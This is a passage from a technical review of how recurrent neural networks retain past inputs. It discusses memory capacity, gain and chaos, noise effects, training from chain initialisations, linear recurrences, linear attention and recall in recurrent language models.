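With other inputs the capacity can fall further. A single relu neuron without recurrent connections has a capacity of 0.73 for normally distributed inputs, so the lower limit of 1 that Ballarin and colleagues give for every network with independent inputs can't be right in general. If normally distributed inputs are extremely strong, the output of each neuron in a saturating network depends only on the sign of the newest input, and the capacity approaches 2/π, or about 0.64.

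The collapse also requires the input to reach every neuron directly. In a chain, input enters only at the first neuron, so b is zero and no σ is large enough to meet the condition. Each neuron holds a rescaled copy of one past input, as in the previous section's tanh chain, so the capacity is N for any input strength.

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that input variance determines whether any fixed non-linear network has maximal or minimal capacity. They assume that the input weights are not sparse, which is true of most echo state networks but not of the chain.

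### Is memory capacity still worth measuring?

Ballarin and colleagues argue that memory capacity can't rank linear networks, because nearly all of them have a capacity of N, and that in non-linear networks it depends on the input as well as the network. They think it may describe how a given network handles a given input, but should not be used to measure the network's inherent quality.

In their 2026 paper, Haruna and Nakajima reply that they study a specific task, the recall of past inputs, for which capacity directly measures performance. They add that the decodabilities at individual delays contain more information than their sum. They also say the dependence on input scale could be useful. The internal connections of a physical device may be hard to change, but an engineer can adjust the strength of its input and use the measured capacity to find a good setting.

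The criticism is sound when researchers compare architectures at a single, arbitrary input scale, because another scale could change the ranking, but it is too strong as a general claim. In the example with 100 neurons, a densely driven random network has a capacity of 1 for two-valued inputs of size 13, while a chain has a capacity of 100. Once the input is specified, that difference comes from the architecture and clearly matters in practice.

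### Gain and the onset of chaos

Random networks with smooth non-linearities need a different theory, particularly at high gain. In the standard model, the entries of W are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the gain. In a large network, the spectral radius of W is close to g and ‖W‖ is close to 2g, so the theorem of Ballarin and colleagues applies only to gains below about one half. In studies of random networks, the most interesting behaviour occurs at gains above one.

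Suppose that f resembles tanh, with a slope of one at zero, and that the network receives no input. If the gain is below one, any activity dies out. If it is above one, activity in a large network fluctuates chaotically and indefinitely. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of a tiny difference between two runs, is then positive.

Besides making the state depend on where the network started, chaos adds variance that has nothing to do with the input.

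Input can suppress chaos. *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) examined the effect of an oscillating input that reached each neuron at a random phase.

*Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports that increasing a constant input to a random network with a gain of 3 steadily reduces the variance of the network's chaotic fluctuations until they stop.

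The flattening of f explains much of this. The recurrent weights amplify small differences between two runs, and the slopes of f shrink them. Input pushes neurons away from the steep centre of f, where the slopes are lower, so it takes a higher gain for differences to grow. The flat parts of f therefore keep the network stable, although they also make the readout less accurate.

### The best gain for a weak shared input

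Haruna and Nakajima (2019) worked out how gain affects memory in discrete-time networks. In their model, which has no added noise, all neurons receive the same weak input through weights of +1 or −1. They checked the theory against simulations of 1,000 neurons.

The squared size of a small difference changes at each step by the factor

g² × (average squared slope) = g² / √(1 + πΣ²)

where Σ² is the variance of a neuron's total input. Chaos begins when this factor exceeds one. Without input, that happens at a gain of 1. An input with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the onset to a gain of 1.18, and one with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves it to 1.28.

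A linear readout depends on the average slope instead. The decodability from a single neuron is

m(k) = m(0) r^k, with r = g² / (1 + (π/2)Σ²)

and m(0) = s² / (σ²(1 + (π/2)Σ²)), where s² is the variance of the input and σ² that of the neuron's activity. Summing over all delays gives m(0)/(1 − r).

Haruna and Nakajima split this sum into the direct memory of the newest input and the network memory of all older inputs, which the network retains only through its recurrent connections. The table shows the values from their formulas for one neuron and an input with a standard deviation of 0.1.

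| Gain | r | Newest input | Older inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 1.18 (onset of chaos) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

As gain rises, total memory declines, but network memory (the memory of older inputs) peaks at a gain of about 1.03. Raising the gain from a low value shifts memory from the newest input to older ones with almost no loss of total memory. Beyond the peak, the network's own activity grows quickly and accounts for a growing share of each neuron's variance. The claim that memory is best near the onset of chaos therefore applies only to the memory of older inputs.

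The theory is less accurate at low gains. At a gain of 0.71, the linear approximation that Haruna and Nakajima use for this range gives 0.58 for the newest input instead of 0.51, though the total hardly changes.

The peak also lies well before the onset of chaos. At the onset, a small difference between two network states neither grows nor shrinks on average. But r is only 0.95 there, so the readable part of an old input's squared trace still falls by 5 per cent per step.

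Stronger inputs move the peak to a higher gain. For a standard deviation of 0.2, the peak is at a gain of about 1.06, according to the formulas. At a fixed gain above one, an intermediate input strength gives the most memory. With a gain of 1.14, network memory is 0.72, 0.75 and 0.74 for standard deviations of 0.1, 0.14 and 0.2. Weakening the input further would reduce memory towards zero, because the network would become chaotic and its own activity would mask the signal. At low gain, by contrast, the weakest inputs give the highest capacity.

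### When the input is vanishingly weak

Taro Toyoizumi and Larry Abbott studied a similar discrete-time network in 2011, also with a shared input and a readout of few neurons. They calculated the signal-to-noise ratio in the limit of a vanishingly weak input, where the input does not affect the onset of chaos. As Haruna and Nakajima recount, the ratio falls rapidly as the gain drops below one, and much more slowly as the gain rises above one. Toyoizumi and Abbott concluded that a network on the chaotic side needs less precise tuning to perform well.

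The formula for r helps explain the asymmetry. At a gain of 0.95 with hardly any activity, r is 0.90, so less than 1 per cent of an old input's squared trace is still readable after 50 steps. At a gain of 1.05, the network's own activity grows until it lowers the average slope to almost exactly 1/g. The extra gain and the lower slope nearly cancel, so r is about 0.9985 and 93 per cent of the squared trace remains after 50 steps.

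Chaos is still not beneficial in itself, because the activity that stabilises r is also background noise when the readout detects the input. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as the gain increases further above one.

### Independent inputs in continuous time

In the continuous-time model of Schuecker and colleagues, neurons' activity decays gradually without input. The signal is the component common to the neurons' independent inputs, and the rest of the input acts as noise. Because the signal is only one of N independent signals, even a readout of all N neurons has a total capacity of at most one for it.

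They found that the total is

M = (σ²/c_0) / √(1 − g² × (average slope)²)

Here σ² is the variance a neuron would have without recurrent connections, and c_0 is its actual variance. If f is linear, c_0 equals σ²/√(1 − g²) and the average slope is one, so M is one for any gain g below one. Any shortfall of M below one in this model is therefore due to the non-linearity.

In continuous time, a network can be locally unstable without being chaotic. Local instability means that at every moment a small difference between two runs would grow in some directions. In discrete-time networks like those Haruna and Nakajima studied, chaos begins as soon as the network becomes locally unstable. In continuous time, fluctuating input also changes the growing directions so quickly that no difference stays aligned with them for long. Schuecker and colleagues call this a dynamic suppression of chaos, in addition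 to the static effect of lower slopes.

Chaos begins only when the variance of the recurrent input to a neuron equals the variance of the neuron's own activity. With σ² = 0.125, this happens at a gain of 1.48.

Network memory, which here excludes what a neuron retains without recurrent connections, peaks at gains between the onset of local instability and the onset of chaos. Local instability amplifies the signal at first, while long-term stability keeps small disturbances from dominating. The best gain depends on the delay. For delays of up to about five times a neuron's time constant, network memory was higher at the onset of local instability than at the onset of chaos. For longer delays it was higher at the onset of chaos, where it decays more slowly. Total memory fell steeply just beyond the onset of chaos.

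### Why the best gains differ

The three studies agree that a gain of at least one is best for older inputs, but their models lead to different optimal values.

| Study | Time | Input | Gain with the best memory of older inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyoizumi and Abbott | discrete | shared, vanishingly weak | 1, where chaos begins |
| Haruna and Nakajima | discrete | shared, standard deviation 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.03 to 1.06, well before chaos |
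| Schuecker and colleagues | continuous | independent for each neuron | between local instability and chaos |

Input strength explains the difference between the two discrete-time studies. With a vanishingly weak input, chaos begins at a gain of one. A stronger input raises this threshold, creating a range of gains in which the driven network is stable but would be chaotic without input. As input strength increases, the best gain also rises into this range, but more gradually than the threshold does.

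Whether time is continuous or discrete matters because the regime that Schuecker and colleagues found best doesn't exist in the discrete-time model. Haruna and Nakajima expect it to appear in discrete-time models with leaky neurons, which keep part of their previous activity, but they did not test this.

Capacities are also hard to compare between networks with shared and independent inputs. With a shared input, nearly all the activity of a stable network comes from the signal being decoded, so a single neuron can reach a total capacity close to one. With independent inputs, most of the activity comes from other signals, which act as noise in the decoding, and only a readout of every neuron could approach the same total.

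These optima may not hold for a readout of all neurons in a noiseless network, because all three theories leave out the correlations between neurons.

### A simpler readout and a lower bound

The 2026 paper by Haruna and Nakajima relates memory to the size of the fluctuations in a network's state. Let p_k be the covariance between the state and the input at delay k, for inputs of variance one. The best readout uses the weights Γ^(-1)p_k. A simpler readout uses p_k itself, multiplied by the best constant, and so makes no correction for overlap. Haruna and Nakajima call its R² the harmonic memory:

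h(k) = |p_k|² / (variance of the state along p_k)

Harmonic memory h(k) never exceeds m(k). The state can be divided into perpendicular directions whose activities are uncorrelated, with variances μ_i. Then m(k) is |p_k|² times a weighted average of 1/μ_i, and h(k) is |p_k|² divided by the average of μ_i with the same weights. The average of reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, so m(k) ≥ h(k). Haruna and Nakajima call this a memory uncertainty relation, since an input can be hard to decode only if the state fluctuates strongly along the direction that encodes it.

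In the linear two-neuron network introduced at the beginning, the best readout recovers the newest input with an R² of 0.98 and the one before it with an R² of 0.55. The harmonic memories for these inputs are 0.75 and 0.39, so much of the readout's accuracy comes from correcting for overlap. R² and harmonic memory are equal for a linear chain in rotated coordinates and approximately equal for large random orthogonal networks. In random Gaussian networks with noise, harmonic memory remained lower than R².

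Harmonic memory is also easier to estimate, because it doesn't require inverting Γ and is less sensitive to chance correlations. For inputs that a network of 800 neurons has forgotten, estimating m(k) from 10,000 time steps gives a value about 0.08 too high. The corresponding error in h(k) is about 0.05 for random orthogonal networks and 0.02 for random Gaussian ones.

The inequality also holds for non-linear networks, but the paper treats them only briefly. If the readout uses a few neurons of a large random network with a function such as tanh, the neurons are almost uncorrelated and have equal variances. There is then almost no overlap to correct, so h(k) approaches m(k).

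### When noise appears to improve memory

*How noise affects memory in linear recurrent networks* (2024) summarizes earlier work as showing that noise normally reduces memory. Haruna and Nakajima found an exception, which they call noise-induced memory. It occurs when the readout ignores every direction in which the state's variance is below a fixed threshold, as is commonly done to avoid very large readout weights.

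In the linear rotated chain with 800 neurons, a squared gain of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the variance without noise falls by a tenth from one direction to the next, so only 22 directions exceed the threshold and the capacity is 22. Noise with a variance of 0.01 per neuron per step builds up in the network and lifts all the other directions above the threshold, so the readout can use the faint traces of older inputs in them. The noise makes each input slightly harder to read, but the formula gives a total capacity of about 24.6. For a random orthogonal network, the capacity rises from 22 to about 23.2.

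Adding noise raises the capacity by much less than the threshold lowers it. Without a threshold or noise, the chain's capacity would be 800. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 in the noiseless chain would raise the capacity from 22 to 44, far more than adding noise does. Haruna and Nakajima state that noise alone only degrades memory, and that the increase from adding noise disappears if the readout uses a fixed number of directions instead of a fixed threshold.

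They nevertheless argue that the effect is more than an artefact of the threshold, because its size depends on the network. In random Gaussian networks the effect was weaker, and capacity began to fall while many directions were still below the threshold. They showed noise-induced memory only in linear networks, so their result is not evidence that noise can restore what a non-linearity has made unreadable.

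## Designing and training networks to keep the past readable

Designers can keep some or all of the recurrence linear and apply non-linear functions elsewhere, as many recent recurrent language models do. This avoids most of the loss that a non-linearity in the recurrence would cause. These models can still fail to recall earlier inputs, because recall also depends on the size of the state and on what the network learns to retrieve.

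### Networks with linear and tanh neurons

Inubushi and Yoshimura tested random networks of 100 neurons in which some neurons applied tanh and the rest were linear, passing on their total input unchanged. The two kinds were randomly connected, so the linear neurons also received signals that tanh had altered. They chose the best gain and input strength for each mixture, as in their comparison of all-linear and all-tanh networks.

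Their first task was again to output sin(ν s_(t-τ)). Tanh networks had done better on it when the target was more curved and the delay short, and linear networks when the target was nearly straight and the delay longer. Mixed networks beat both pure types over a broad range of ν and τ, and a few neurons of the other kind were often enough. At ν = 1, making 10 of the 100 neurons in a linear network non-linear reduced the error considerably. Making 20 of the 100 neurons in a tanh network linear also reduced the error considerably at a delay of one step, but at a delay of five steps a tanh network needed a larger share of linear neurons.

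Adding a few tanh neurons to a linear network helps because the target is non-linear. At ν = 1 the target is close to s − s³/6, and linear neurons can recall s but cannot produce the s³ term.

Inubushi and Yoshimura also used two standard benchmarks. One was to forecast the measured output of a chaotic laser. The other was to reproduce a NARMA series, which they defined as

y_t = 0.3 y_(t-1) + 0.05 y_(t-1) (y_(t-1) + … + y_(t-m)) + 1.5 s_t s_(t-m) + 0.1

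with inputs between 0 and 0.5. A larger m demands both longer memory and more non-linear computation. The table gives the error of the best mixed network as a fraction of the all-tanh network's error.

| Task | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Laser, three steps ahead | about 0.5 |
| NARMA, m = 1 | about 0.008 |
| NARMA, m = 5 | about 0.5 |
| NARMA, m = 10 | almost 1 |

The largest improvement came on the task that needs the least memory, m = 1, so longer memory is unlikely to be the main reason. In this task, the readout needs the product of the two latest inputs, which tanh neurons supply only together with much stronger linear terms. The linear neurons may help by letting the readout subtract those terms, as the extra neurons did in the earlier four-neuron example.

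The laser results fit a trade-off between memory and non-linearity better. In the best networks, about 90 per cent of the neurons were tanh, and the best share of linear neurons grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. An all-linear network could not do the task. Inubushi and Yoshimura compared their one-step forecasts with results published by Rodan and Tiňo, and conjectured from this that replacing a few tanh neurons with linear ones helps as much as doubling the number of tanh neurons.

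Yokota and colleagues kept every neuron non-linear and put a linear delay line in front of the network, so that it received the last ten inputs at every step. They also tried sending the current input straight to the readout. These changes improved the R² of a 200-neuron tanh network on NARMA tasks with delays of up to 15 steps, and the delay line contributed most.

To prevent saturation, they divided the input weights by the number of steps in the delay line. With ten steps, this cuts the variance of each neuron's external input to about a tenth. They tuned each network's input strength separately for the NARMA tests but kept it fixed for the capacity measurements described earlier. Part of the rise in low-degree capacity may therefore come from weaker inputs.

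### Training networks that start as chains

An echo state network keeps its initial recurrent weights, so a past input that is unreadable at the start stays unreadable. Gradient descent can change those weights and might improve a poor memory. Orhan and Pitkow asked whether the initial weights still matter after training. They trained all the weights of networks whose recurrent weights began as a scaled identity matrix, a random orthogonal matrix, a chain, or a chain with feedback, which adds weak backward connections.

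Their hardest memory test was a 500-step copy task. The first ten inputs are symbols drawn from eight possibilities. Blanks follow until a cue near the end, when the network must output the ten symbols in order, so it has to retain each symbol for 490 steps. The networks had 100 elu neurons. A run counted as successful if its error fell below half that of a random baseline.

| Starting network | Successful runs |
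|---|---|
| Identity | 0 of 594 |
| Random orthogonal | 0 of 594 |
| Chain | 46 of 462 |
| Chain with feedback | 11 of 462 |

The runs combined different gains, learning rates and random seeds, so the counts partly reflect which settings Orhan and Pitkow searched.

In the successful runs, the chain must have acquired new connections that kept the symbols circulating, because its initial memory is too short for the task. A chain of 100 neurons loses every input after at most 100 steps, whatever its gain or non-linearity. When the first symbol is due, the untrained chain's state depends only on blanks and the cue, so no decoder could recover the symbol. Gradient descent also cannot at first connect an output error to the symbol's arrival, because the symbol no longer affects the state.

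The orthogonal networks also had enough neurons for the task, so their size does not explain why they failed. Ten symbols with eight possibilities each take up at most 80 directions, and the networks had 100 neurons. The blanks need no storage because they are always the same. Orhan and Pitkow note that an earlier network learned the 500-step task with 128 neurons and a unitary matrix, the complex-number counterpart of an orthogonal one.

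The chain also had the most successful runs at adding two marked numbers from a sequence of 750 and at recognising handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in scrambled order.

The gains in language modelling were small. The table gives test error, in bits per word in the first column and bits per character in the others, so lower is better. The last row is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses learned gates to control what it keeps.

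| Network | Penn Treebank, words | Penn Treebank, characters | enwik8 (Wikipedia text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 6.550 | 1.312 | 1.783 |
| Random orthogonal | 6.557 | 1.312 | 1.843 |
| Chain | 6.514 | 1.308 | 1.803 |
| Chain with feedback | 6.510 | 1.307 | 1.774 |
| Three-layer LSTM | 5.878 | 1.175 | 1.232 |

On the word task, the choice of starting matrix changed the error by at most 0.05 bits, while the LSTM's error was more than 0.6 bits lower. When Orhan and Pitkow used the chain to initialise the LSTM's own weights, the LSTM did no better than with an orthogonal start (5.935 and 5.937 bits per word). There was no clear difference on the two character tasks either.

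### The structure that training produced

Training made the orthogonal networks less normal. Orhan and Pitkow measured this by subtracting the sum of the squared eigenvalue magnitudes from the sum of the squared weights and taking the square root. The result is zero for any normal matrix, including an orthogonal one. After training, it was 2.74 for the 100-neuron networks on the addition task and 2.72 for the 25-neuron networks on the digit task. Chains of 100 and 25 neurons with weights of one would score 9.95 and 4.90. An increase from zero means little by itself, since almost any change to an orthogonal matrix makes it non-normal.

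In a more informative analysis, they sent a single pulse into each trained network, ordered the neurons by when their activity peaked, and averaged the weights at each distance between neurons in this order. Connections from earlier to later neurons were stronger on average than those in the opposite direction. Before training, this asymmetry was absent or much weaker.

The pattern suggests that activity passes along a sequence of neurons, which may form a chain or a ring. A ring has the same forward connections as a chain, plus one from the last neuron back to the first. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, found that small trained networks produced such sequences in two ways. In some networks the state passed through a region where it changes very slowly, and in others it followed a closed loop. The two kinds differed only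 after the trial, when the looping networks repeated the sequence.

A network designed by Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, can learn how non-normal to be. They write the recurrent matrix as

W = P (Λ + T) Pᵀ

P is orthogonal, and Λ consists of two-by-two rotations, each scaled by its own gain. T has non-zero entries only below the diagonal, so it passes activity in only one direction. If T is zero and every gain is one, W is orthogonal.

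With 128 neurons, the network did as well as orthogonal ones on a copy task with a 200-step delay, and its T was practically zero after training. This fits the task, because a pure chain of 128 neurons would lose the symbols before the cue, while a rotation keeps them in the state.

When Kerg and colleagues trained the network to predict the next character in Penn Treebank text, T acquired a chain-like structure. The network's error was 1.47 bits per character, compared with 1.49 for the best orthogonal network with the same number of parameters. An LSTM reached 1.37. Kerg and colleagues conclude that non-normal connections help when a network must keep computing with its inputs, and that orthogonal connections are enough when it only has to store them. Their result on the copy task is further evidence that a non-linear network can remember past inputs even if its connection matrix is normal.

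### Memory and ease of training

A network that succeeds on a task may have suffered less interference or been easier to train. Its success doesn't show which, because both depend on the product of slopes and weights that determines how an old input affects the state. Gradient descent multiplies an output error by the same slopes and weights when it traces the error back to that input, so a tiny product weakens both the trace of the input and the training signal. If the product changes with later inputs, a fixed readout loses accuracy and the training signal fluctuates from one sequence to the next.

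In their copy experiments, Kerg and colleagues used modReLU in every network without gates. This function shifts the magnitude of a neuron's activity by a learned offset and keeps its sign. The offset has no effect at the start of training, so the networks begin linear. Kerg and colleagues call this linear start critical because, they say, a non-linearity makes the copy task very hard to solve. Their orthogonal networks learned the task quickly, while those of Orhan and Pitkow, which used elu and a longer delay, never learned it. But a linear start both removes interference and keeps the training signal intact, so this comparison cannot show which effect mattered.

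Kurtkaya and colleagues show that training alone can strongly limit memory. They analysed a one-variable model that must wait before responding. The model could not learn above a certain learning rate, and this limit fell with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay makes the maximum learning rate 16 to 32 times smaller. They also trained more than 35,000 recurrent networks to remember a cue and respond after a delay. The networks had little trouble with a version of the task that did not require a delayed response.

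Orhan and Pitkow measured linear decodability only in untrained networks. Also measuring it after training, in networks that had learned equally easily, would help separate the two explanations.

### Keeping the state linear

A more direct remedy is to remove the non-linearity from the recurrence. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, built networks from layers of the form

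x_t = A x_(t-1) + B u_t

Here u_t is the layer's input and x_t is its state. A small non-linear network then processes each state separately and passes the result to the next layer. The network's output never feeds back into the state of the layer it came from. State-space models, a family of layers derived from linear differential equations, have the same structure.

This design avoids distorting an input again at every time step. In a tanh network, an input from 1,000 steps ago has gone through tanh 1,001 times. In a six-layer network with this design, it passes through at most six non-linear blocks, however old it is. The first layer's state is an exact weighted sum of past inputs and contains no products of them. Higher layers do receive such products, because the blocks below them compute non-linear functions of states that mix several inputs.

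Orvieto and colleagues changed only the recurrence in a six-layer network to isolate the effect of the non-linearity. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on four tasks with long input sequences.

| Recurrence | Images, read pixel by pixel | Nested list operations | Text classification | Document matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relu | 69.7 | 37.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
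| Linear | 72.2 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The linear version was the most accurate on every task, by 0.2 to 6.5 percentage points. On two other, harder tasks, none of the three versions did better than guessing. Solving those required further changes, such as keeping every eigenvalue's magnitude below one during training and normalising the activity. Orvieto and colleagues call the resulting layer a linear recurrent unit.

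These tasks test classification instead of recall, and Orvieto and colleagues report that non-linear recurrence can also slow training. So although the comparison shows that a deep network can work without recurrent non-linearity, it doesn't measure how much interference removing the non-linearity prevented.

Speed is another reason to use linear recurrence. Two successive linear steps with inputs b_1 and b_2 combine into a single linear step:

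A(Ax + b_1) + b_2 = A²x + (Ab_1 + b_2)

A computer can process 1,024 steps of a linear recurrence in ten rounds by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. In *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, Martin and Cundy (2017) used this method to make several recurrent architectures up to nine times faster, and trained one on a task with a dependency spanning a million steps.

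Slow training no longer rules out non-linear recurrent networks. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train classical non-linear recurrent networks in parallel, and reports networks with 7 billion parameters that are competitive with Transformers. Transformers, the dominant type of language model, keep a record of every earlier input instead of a fixed-size state.

### What a linear state still loses

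Even with a linear recurrence, a linear readout of a state of N numbers can recover at most N independent inputs. A non-linear block after the state can sometimes recover more, as with the mostly zero inputs discussed earlier, but it can't tell apart input histories that lead to the same state.

Old inputs also fade. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) notes that a fixed-size state has a finite memory horizon, which depends on how fast its components decay. After 100 steps, a component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 retains 0.003 per cent of an input, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.999 retains 90 per cent.

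However, slow decay isn't always best for a task. In the theory presented in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023), eigenvalues close to one in magnitude help reconstruct the input, but successful training moved them slightly inward from the unit circle.

Many newer layers, including those of the Mamba models, let the current input control how much of the old state to keep. The update is still linear in the state, but the state is no longer linear in the past inputs. Suppose a later input sets the retained share to 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. The average share is 0.75 and the average square is 0.625, so after one such step a fixed linear readout recovers at most 0.75²/0.625, or 90 per cent, of the variance of an older input. After ten independent steps the limit is 35 per cent. Products of inputs again interfere with linear decoding, although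 the network can now use them to discard unwanted inputs.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

In linear attention, the state is a matrix. Each token (a word or part of a word) produces a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t, and the layer adds their product to the state:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

To look up a value, the layer multiplies the state by a query vector. If all keys have length one and are perpendicular to one another, querying with a stored key returns its value exactly. If two keys have an inner product of 0.5, querying with k_1 returns v_1 + 0.5 v_2.

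A better query can undo this overlap as long as the keys are linearly independent, so keys with d entries allow exact recall of up to d arbitrary values. DeltaNet, a widely used variant, reduces the overlap as it writes. It subtracts what the state already returns for the new key from the new value and adds only the difference to the state. In the example, k_2 then returns exactly v_2, but k_1 returns 0.75 v_1 + 0.5 v_2 instead of v_1.

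In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained single layers to copy random tokens. DeltaNet and two related layers copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention copied the earlier tokens more accurately.

They also measured how recall depends on S, the number of entries in the state. A layer trained to look up values by their keys retrieved about S/32 pairs when the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens. Layers trained to copy reproduced about S/30 tokens. Changing the number of parameters or the shape of the state made much less difference. Accuracy fell gradually as they presented more pairs, as expected from increasing overlap.

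At the size used in the language models, a single layer's state holds about 130,000 numbers. A layer of this size correctly copied 91 per cent of 4,096 random tokens with plain linear attention and 90 per cent with DeltaNet. A variant with the same state size and a separate learned decay rate for each channel copied only 48.5 per cent, because many of its channels kept erasing what they had stored.

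### Linear and non-linear recurrence on recall tasks

Direct comparisons tend to favour linear recurrence, but they rarely give both kinds of network the same amount of state. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small architectures on 16 tasks. The two non-linear recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU (a related gated network), did poorly at recalling and copying, as did most linear networks with a diagonal recurrent matrix. Attention and some DeltaNet-type layers did well. The LSTM and GRU were the best at tracking a changing quantity, such as a running sum modulo 10, where linear recurrence and attention scored close to zero.

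The GRU's state had 256 numbers (four layers of 64 neurons), while DeltaNet's had 4,096. The task required copying 128 tokens. By the S/30 rule, the GRU should be able to copy about 9 tokens and DeltaNet about 137. This is only a rough guide, because the rule comes from single linear layers and a larger vocabulary, but state size alone could explain the difference.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, argue that state size is the main cause. Non-linear networks with vector states scored about 20 points below two leading types of linear network on retrieval from real text. A conventional non-linear layer needs a recurrent weight for every pair of neurons, so a state of 130,000 numbers would require about 17 billion weights. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by giving a non-linear network a matrix state, which it updates with products of keys and values.

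A 7-billion-parameter model that combined this network with attention layers had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than that of an equivalent linear hybrid whose recurrent layers had states three times as large. Attention can retrieve earlier tokens by itself, so this result doesn't measure the recall of the non-linear layers alone.

Linear recurrence can also fail where an LSTM partly succeeds. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) tested both on a recall task. S4D, a state-space model with fixed linear dynamics, failed in every setting, while LSTMs reached about 60 per cent, and only with ten times the capacity and training data. A network with a fixed linear state can retain every input and still fail such a task, because the state adds the traces of a key and its value but never multiplies them. Later layers then have to match values to keys. Linear attention stores the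 product of key and value directly.

### When the state has room but the network doesn't recall

Training explains some failures that look like limits of the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models of about 340 million parameters a passage repeated exactly and measured how well they predicted the second copy. With 2,048 tokens, a model with ordinary attention was right 95.4 per cent of the time, and DeltaNet was right 56 per cent of the time. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was about 50 per cent, hardly better than without the first copy.

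After further training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens without a larger state, but it lost much of its general ability. When it had no earlier copy to use, its next-token prediction accuracy fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

Predicting ordinary text rarely requires recall. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample, only 1.7 per cent of tokens completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same context. They therefore repeated some sentences within the training text and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. Using both methods for the last fifth of training raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four linear architectures. Perplexity on general text rose by 2.0.

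*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) found a similar gap between storage and learning. Networks that could recall 32 pairs fell to chance when they had to find 4 pairs among irrelevant tokens. Training them with gradually increasing distances raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000 with the same architecture. Boesch and Wee attribute the original failure to interference when few tokens provide a training signal, and rule out a lack of capacity.

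They also found that a short convolution, which lets a layer combine a few neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, added about 0.5 to recall accuracy in both types of linear recurrence they tested. Researchers comparing architectures can therefore mistake the effect of a missing convolution for a weakness of the recurrence.

Task scores don't show whether a past input is missing from the state or merely unused. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes a more direct test, where a separately trained decoder reconstructs earlier text from the state of a frozen Mamba model. The decoder is non-linear, so it can recover inputs that a linear readout would miss.
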